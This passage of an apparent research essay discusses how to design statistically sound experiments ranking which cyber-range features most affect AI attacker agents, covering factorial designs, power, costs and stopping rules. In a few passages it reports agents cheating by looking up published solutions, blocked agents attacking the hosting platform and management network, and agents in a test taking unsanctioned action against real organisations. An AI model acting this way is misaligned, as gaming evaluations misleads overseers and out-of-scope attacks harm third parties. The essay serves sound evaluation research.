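| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 12.2% | 16.2% | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max, Qwen Code | 13.0% | 17.9% | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| Kimi-2.6, Kimi Code | 5.7% | 13.0% | 7.3 | 2.5 |

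The briefing helped Opus 4.7 twice as much as Kimi-2.6 in percentage points, but about equally in odds. The difference in points comes from Kimi-2.6 starting so low.

Measuring gains in log-odds doesn't remove every difference, though. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran in the same harness as Opus 4.7 and started only slightly behind it, but gained much less by either measure. They may be worse at acting on a description of a weakness. Chance could also explain part of the gap, since each agent had only three attempts on eight ranges.

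### Why a ranking may not last

A change in baseline skill cannot by itself reverse which of two features has the larger effect. If one feature lowers every agent's log-odds of success by 2 and another lowers them by 1, the first lowers every agent's success rate by more percentage points. When success rates are near 0% or 100%, the two effects may be too small to tell apart, but the first is still larger.

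The ranking of features can reverse if models improve faster at handling one feature than another, and they seem to. With ordinary commands, the models of early 2025 mostly failed at the entrance to MHBench's networks, so an evaluator ranking the obstacles would have put the entrance first. Hidden sub-networks would have seemed unimportant, because agents rarely got far enough to look for them. A year later, a hidden sub-network stopped Opus 4.6 in EnterpriseA.

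Progress is uneven on individual tasks too. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI notes that newer models do better than their predecessors on average but worse on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. A feature that stopped last year's agents might stop this year's far less often, or occasionally more often, so a builder can't assume its effect will shrink only slightly.

A ranking of fidelity dimensions found with one generation of models may not hold for the next. It might still help predict how open-weight models will perform a few months later, when they reach a similar level of skill. But GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and then stalled on a network where Opus 4.6 kept going, so models that score the same on narrow tasks may have trouble with different features.

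## What experiment would show which dimensions matter most?

No published experiment appears to have varied several fidelity dimensions on the same networks with the same agent, so nobody can yet rank the dimensions from direct evidence. Such an experiment could use standard statistics. The main difficulties would be building networks that differ only in the intended way and making sure every run tests what it should.

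### Changing one feature cleanly

The builders start with one network, copy it and change a single feature in the copy. They keep the goal, flags, instructions, tools and budget the same. RangeBench varied the number of irrelevant hosts this way, with four versions of different sizes for each attack route.

The builders then need to prove that an attacker can solve both versions. They can write a reference solution, a script that follows a known route to the goal, and run it on both before the agent starts. If it fails on one version, they should repair or discard the whole pair, because the other version would have no match.

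A failed run is harder to interpret when a defender responds, because the defender may have closed the route. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an agent took over most or all of the hosts on each professional range before any defender arrived, which shows only that a route existed at the start. Rerunning the reference solution after each failed run would help explain the failure. If the solution still works, the agent missed an open route; otherwise, the defender had probably closed it.

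The builders also have to check that the added feature works as intended. The alias2-mini defender that put its firewall rules on its own machine left the network almost undefended, but its session still counts as defended. The builders could send a harmless test alert before the run to see whether a defender receives alerts and can act on the right machines. If they add simulated staff, they should check that the logs contain the staff's logins and file use. If they replace one kind of weakness with another, they must confirm that the old one no longer works. Checking what the attack machine could reach would have caught the router mistake on Zero Energy.

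Some defenders will pass the check and break later. If the range failed to start the defender, the evaluator should repeat the run. But if the defender locked itself out, as alias2-mini did after four hours, the run should count, because a company that installed that defender would risk the same lockout. Leaving those runs out would overstate how much defenders help.

The evaluator also needs to check that legitimate services still work. Scripts can simulate staff who log in, open a file and send a message every few minutes, and the evaluator can report their success rate alongside the attacker's. On EnterpriseA, this check would have shown that the whole-network defenders with perfect scores also caused outages.

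### Runs that cheat and runs that break

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a team of agents inflated its score on Dante by looking up published solutions. The paper reports that adding a rule against this to the agents' instructions reduced the problem. Cutting the range off from the internet would be safer, because it doesn't depend on the agents obeying a rule.

Cheating is common enough to plan for. In July 2026, AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI also disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, which is a stronger reason to isolate a range from the internet. Real attackers have internet access, so builders could give agents an offline copy of ordinary technical documentation.

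Cheating can also distort a comparison if agents do it more when they are stuck. Blocked attackers in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* began attacking the platform that hosted the range and the network used to manage it. If agents do this more in a hardened version and sometimes succeed, that version will look easier than it is. Evaluators need to read the records of all successful runs in every setting, not only the surprising ones.

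Technical faults can also distort averages. On Dante, dropped connections and hung tools ended eight of Claude Opus 4.5's ten solo runs early, so an average over all ten would mostly have measured the reliability of the connection and tools. Newer tests also lose runs to faults, as happened with GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy.

Discarding runs lost to faults can bias the result. Suppose half of all runs would succeed, successes take 4 hours, failures run to a 12-hour limit, and each hour carries a 5% chance that a fault ends the run. Faults would end 19% of the successes (1 − 0.95⁴) and 46% of the failures (1 − 0.95¹²) early. Among the surviving runs, the success rate would be 60% instead of 50%. Repeating lost runs from the beginning wouldn't remove the bias, because faults would again end a larger share of the failures. A better approach is to save the state of the range and the agent regularly,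 so that a run can resume after a fault, and to report how many runs each setting lost.

Long runs also expose weaknesses in the harness. In sessions of more than eight hours, the harness in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* lost passwords and scan results when it compressed its record, so the agent repeated work. Agents also occasionally stopped until an operator told them to continue. Both problems would affect defended runs more if those runs last longer, and an evaluator could mistake their effects for those of the defence. The evaluator could at least handle every pause the same way by sending an automatic message to continue after a fixed time.

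### Holding the attacker's aim fixed

*ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing AI defenders, is useful for deciding what to hold constant. It divides a test into five parts: the attacker's intent, the environment, the records the environment produces, the agent under test and the rules the agent must follow. The evaluator fixes the intent and the rules, then varies the environment, which also changes the records.

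Their description of each range has a fixed region and a free region. The fixed region contains whatever the attack requires, which for a ransomware campaign might include Windows account services. The free region contains everything else, such as the layout, the age of the software and the monitoring system. Builders change only the free region, so every version remains a valid setting for the same attack.

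To try this out, Barbieri and colleagues wrote one ransomware attack as 11 events: five malicious, three unrelated, and three legitimate actions that looked malicious. They recorded the same events in three log formats and gave them to two rule-based defenders. Both defenders detected all five malicious events in every format. But in the third format, the simpler defender identified the source of only three, because that format stores a program and its network connection in separate rows. The other defender could join the rows and identified the source of all five.

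The team confirmed that the third format contained all the necessary evidence, so missing records did not cause the loss. They also varied how often the misleading legitimate events appeared. The share of correct detections fell from 100% to 29% as these events became more frequent. The 40-point loss from the change of format stayed exactly the same, so the two changes had separate effects.

Claude Opus 4.8 detected all the malicious events in two formats and one of the five in the third. It exceeded its reading budget on the third, so the format, the budget, or both could explain the events it missed.

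ARENA needs one change before it can test AI attackers. Its attack follows a set sequence of techniques, while an AI attacker chooses its own. A change in the network should be able to affect that choice, so the evaluator should keep the attacker's goal, instructions, tools and budget the same but let it choose its route. Barbieri and colleagues also warn against "silently changing several denominators at once", which can easily happen with flags. The same attack on EnterpriseA scores 67% or zero depending on which machines hold the flags.

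ARENA also replays the ordinary background events without an attack, to penalize a defender for its false alarms. The same idea would work unchanged on a range, where a session with staff and a defender but no attacker would show how much disruption the defender causes by itself.

### Adding features or removing them

An evaluator could start with a simple range and add one feature, or start with a realistic range and remove one. The two methods can produce very different results when features interact. The invented rates below are for a network with a short or long path to the goal, with and without a defender.

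| Invented case | Short path, no defender | Long path, no defender | Short path, defender | Long path, defender | Adding a defender to the simple range | Removing it from the realistic range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The features reinforce each other | 80% | 75% | 75% | 30% | −5 | +45 |
| Either feature is nearly enough alone | 80% | 35% | 35% | 30% | −45 | +5 |

In the upper row, an evaluator who adds a defender to the simple range would conclude that defenders hardly matter, while one who removes a defender from the realistic range would conclude that they matter a great deal. In the lower row, the conclusions are reversed. All four measurements are correct, but they describe the defender's effect on different networks.

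Adding features one after another doesn't solve this. In the upper row, lengthening the path first causes a 5-point drop and then adding the defender causes a 45-point drop, so the defender seems to matter more. Adding the defender first makes the path seem to matter more. Five features have 120 possible orders, and each could produce a different ranking.

In Rigaki and colleagues' simulation, testing only on the small network would have made the defender look much less important than it was on the full network.

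Removing features from a realistic range is usually better than adding them to a simple one for judging whether a score carries over to a real company, because real networks have most of these features at once. But if the agent already fails every time on the realistic range, removing one feature may not change the result. Adding features is more useful to a builder who has a simple range and money for one improvement. A factorial design avoids the choice by measuring each feature's effect across both simple and realistic networks.

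### Five factors and sixteen combinations

A manageable experiment could have five factors with two settings each.

| Factor | Setting 0 | Setting 1 | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | Two machines to take | Six machines to take | No shortcut to the goal |
| Responding defender | The system records alerts and nobody acts | An AI defender acts on them | The defender can change the right machines |
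| Irrelevant hosts and user activity | Neither | 40 extra hosts and simulated staff | The hosts respond and the staff complete their work |
| Type of weakness | Known software flaws | Careless settings and reused passwords | The other kind doesn't work |
| Starting position | A foothold on a staff machine | Outside the network | Internal machines are out of reach from outside |

Path length could plausibly have a large effect. On RangeBench, Kimi-K3 got past each later machine about 87% of the time. At that rate, it would finish a two-machine path 76% of the time (0.87²) and a six-machine path 43% of the time (0.87⁶). The extra machines should hold new problems, because copies of the same problem would add much less work.

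The third factor breaks the rule about changing one feature at a time. Irrelevant hosts probably hinder an agent, while staff files might help it, so a result near zero could mean that neither matters or that their effects cancel out. Keeping useful passwords out of the staff files would make cancellation less likely, but the experiment would then test only whether user activity distracts the agent.

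Five factors with two settings each have 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A half-fraction uses 16 of them, chosen to keep the factors balanced. One way is to keep the combinations in which an odd number of factors are at setting 1. Five combinations have one factor at setting 1, ten have three and one has all five. Each factor is then at setting 1 in eight of the 16 combinations, and any two factors are both at setting 1 in four.

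With 12 runs per combination, the experiment has 192 runs. To measure the defender's main effect, the evaluator compares the 96 runs that had a defender with the 96 that didn't. The other factors are equally common in both groups, so they don't bias the comparison. The evaluator then reuses the same 192 runs to measure the effects of path length, starting position and the other factors.

The half-fraction can't distinguish some complicated effects from simpler ones. An apparent interaction between path length and the defender, for instance, could be a three-way interaction among the other factors. Experimenters usually accept this because three-way interactions tend to be small, though nobody has tested that for AI attackers.

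Running all 32 combinations six times each would take the same 192 runs as the half-fraction, estimate main effects just as precisely, and avoid this ambiguity. The half-fraction saves only the work of preparing and checking 16 more combinations, and that saving is limited because an evaluator can change the defender and the starting position without rebuilding the network. If scripts do the checking, the full set is probably the better choice.

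In either design, the runs should use more than one base network. For the half-fraction, the builders could make 12 base networks and use each one once in every combination. An unusually hard base network would then affect both settings of every factor equally.

The effect of weakness type would still be the hardest to measure, because 12 base networks might provide only 12 examples of each type. With a spread of 30 points between weaknesses, the measured difference would typically be off by about 12 points (30 × √(2/12)). Each base network would need eight versions, or 96 in total, which is too many to build by hand. Software like RangeFactory could generate them, though probably with less detail than a range like Zero Energy.

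### How many runs are enough?

Power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect that really exists. Evaluators often aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. To detect a drop from 50% to 30% on those terms, the number of runs needed at each setting is

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7))² / 0.2² ≈ 93.

The 0.4 is the average of the two success rates, and the 0.2 is the difference between them. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The factorial design has 96 runs at each setting, slightly more than the formula requires. By the same formula, an experiment with ten runs at each setting, a common number in published range tests, would detect this drop only about one time in seven.

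Changing one factor at a time is less efficient than the factorial design because most runs provide information about only one factor. It requires 558 runs, 93 for a shared baseline and 93 for each of five altered versions. Putting more of the runs into the baseline could reduce the total to about 490, but that is still two and a half times as many as in the factorial design, and the results would not show how the factors interact.

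Interactions need more runs than main effects because they are differences between differences. To measure an interaction between two factors, the evaluator divides the 192 runs into four groups of 48. At an average success rate of 40%, the standard error is √(2 × 0.24/96), or about 7 points, for a main effect and √(4 × 0.24/48), or about 14 points, for an interaction. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, so detecting a 20-point interaction with the same power as a 20-point main effect takes about 768 runs.

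| Design | Combinations | Runs | Main effect it can detect | Interaction it can detect | Attacker's cost at $168 a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 6 | 558 | 20 points, from the baseline only | None | $94,000 |
| Half-fraction | 16 | 192 | 20 points | About 40 points | $32,000 |
| Half-fraction with four times the runs | 16 | 768 | About 10 points | About 20 points | $129,000 |

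The smaller half-fraction would therefore probably detect an interaction as strong as the one in the upper row of the earlier example, but it could easily miss an interaction half as strong. Five factors have ten possible pairs, so testing every pair and all five main effects takes 15 tests. If none of the effects were real, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 54% (1 − 0.95¹⁵). The evaluator should name the most plausible interactions in advance. The interaction between defender and path length is an obvious candidate, because a longer attack gives a defender more time.

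All of these numbers assume that the agent succeeds in a moderate share of runs. An evaluator should use a small trial to pick the model and budget, since most runs would be wasted on an agent that almost always fails or almost always succeeds.

### Why the bill could be higher

The $168 in the table is the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, all of which succeeded. A successful run ends when the agent reaches the goal, while a failed one may continue until the budget runs out.

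A feature that makes a network harder also makes it more expensive to test, because more runs reach the token limit. If the limit is 200 million tokens and the price per token is the same as on Zero Energy, where the median run used 73.1 million, a run that reaches the limit would cost about $460. If 40% of the 192 runs succeeded at $168 each and the rest reached the limit, the total would be about $66,000, twice the estimate in the table.

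Half the runs would also need an AI defender. Defenders cost between $1.31 and $63 in the one-hour sessions in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, and one that runs throughout a 15-hour attack would probably cost more. Neither figure includes the cost of the machines or the people who check the transcripts.

Time is easier to manage, since 192 runs of 15.4 hours each would take 123 days one after another but only about eight days on 16 copies of the range. The evaluator should put the runs in random order so that a model update or server problems don't mainly affect one setting.

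### Analysing the runs

Comparing 96 runs with 96 gives a first estimate of each effect. A mixed-effects logistic regression uses the same data more fully, because it estimates all the effects together and allows for some base networks being harder than others. For a single run, the model is

log-odds of success = b₀ + b₁ × path + b₂ × defender + b₃ × noise + b₄ × weakness + b₅ × start + b₆ × (path × defender) + u.

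Each factor equals −½ at setting 0 and +½ at setting 1, so b₂ is the average change in log-odds from adding a defender. A drop from 50% to 30% is a change of about −0.85 in log-odds. The term b₆ measures one interaction, and the evaluator can add others.

The last term, u, is the same for all runs on one base network and varies between networks. The regression treats the 12 networks as a sample from a larger population and estimates how widely they differ. It is called "mixed" because it combines the fixed b terms with u, which varies at random. Without u, the regression would treat 16 runs on the same base network as if they came from 16 unrelated networks. With more data, the evaluator could also let the defender's effect vary between networks.

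Flags from one run need the same care because they can be correlated. In EnterpriseA, for example, ten flags were behind a single connection. To estimate the number of independent observations, statisticians divide the total number of flags by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of flags per run and ρ is the typical correlation between two flags in a run. If ρ is 0.5, ten runs with 30 flags each produce 300 results but only about 19 independent observations. The safest approach is to count each run once, as a success or failure, and use flags and times to explain where runs stopped.

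GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, the usual 95% lower limit. At that rate, 12 successes in a row would have only a 2.5% chance (p¹² = 0.025). An added feature could lower the true rate from 99% to 80%, and the agent would still win all 12 runs about 7% of the time.

### When to stop

Stopping an experiment as soon as a result looks convincing makes false findings more likely. Suppose a feature has no effect, and an evaluator tests for a difference after each fifth of the runs and stops at the first significant result. The chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

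A safer rule is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. AISI's open-source tool optstop follows this rule, and *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes two ways it does so. The tool stops collecting data when the credible interval, the range that probably contains the true success rate, is narrower than a chosen width. It can also stop when further runs no longer narrow the interval much. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool requires more evidence, because one rare success may be the most important result of a test.

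Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each. It would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the trials, changing scores by at most 2.2 points. But those trials were answers to exam questions and writing tasks. AISI's *Optimal stopping* says that smaller designs may save less, but that avoiding even a few long agent runs is worthwhile.

A range experiment would be very small by these standards. Pilditch aimed for an interval 5 percentage points wide with a 97% probability of containing the true value. At a success rate of 40%, that takes roughly 1,800 independent runs. An experiment with 96 runs would give an interval about 22 points wide, so it would never meet Pilditch's precision rule for stopping. It might meet the other stopping rule while the interval was still wide.

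The intervals can also be too narrow. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time, and he warns that the problem may be worse near 0% and 100%.

For this design, applying a precision rule to the five main effects would make more sense than applying it to each combination. To keep the factors balanced, the evaluator could finish all 16 combinations on one base network before checking the intervals and deciding whether to use another. Optstop's shadow mode, which records when it would have stopped the evaluation but lets it continue, would be a sensible choice for a first experiment.

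### Checking the ranking on a live network

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would rank features only for the test networks it used. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* argues that synthetic environments give a limited understanding of real-world use. The case study describes AI scanning government code for weaknesses, not breaking into networks, but the same caution applies to tests of attackers.

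The best evidence comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, which tested agents and professionals on a university's live network and introduced a harness called ARTEMIS. Both groups received an ordinary student account. Participants scored higher for finding weaknesses that were serious and technically difficult. The table compares four harnesses that all used GPT-5.

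| Harness | Success on Cybench, a set of puzzles | Score on the live network |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| Codex | – | 38.6 |
| CyAgent | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| Incalmo | – | No findings |

ARTEMIS and CyAgent scored almost the same on the puzzles, but ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as much on the live network. Incalmo, which did well on MHBench, stalled during exploration, which the researchers attribute to its rigid task plan. A ranking of harnesses from MHBench would therefore have predicted results on this network poorly, and a ranking of network features from one test network could likewise fail to hold on another.

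The comparison also has limits. The researchers made one run per agent and say their samples are too small for statistical tests. The live task was to report as many vulnerabilities as possible, while Incalmo's task on MHBench was to steal data. The university's staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so even this live network lacked a realistic response to an attack.

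A live test could still check part of a ranking. Researchers could run agents against the same live network with and without a student account, or with the network's normal blocking on and off. If a responding defender had the largest effect in the ranges, it should also have a large effect in the live test.

Such a test would have to be small. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost $291 for 16 hours, so 93 runs at each of two settings would cost about $54,000. They would also take almost 3,000 hours, and in the original study a researcher watched every session in case the agent did any harm. With ten runs at each setting, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 60 points or more. The network would also change during the test, because a responsible organisation fixes the serious weaknesses that a test reveals.

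The ARTEMIS paper suggests building copies of live environments that others can run repeatedly. Like any range, a copy may leave out something important. But researchers could run agents a few times on both the copy and the original to check for large differences, then use the copy for the hundreds of runs that a live network can't support.
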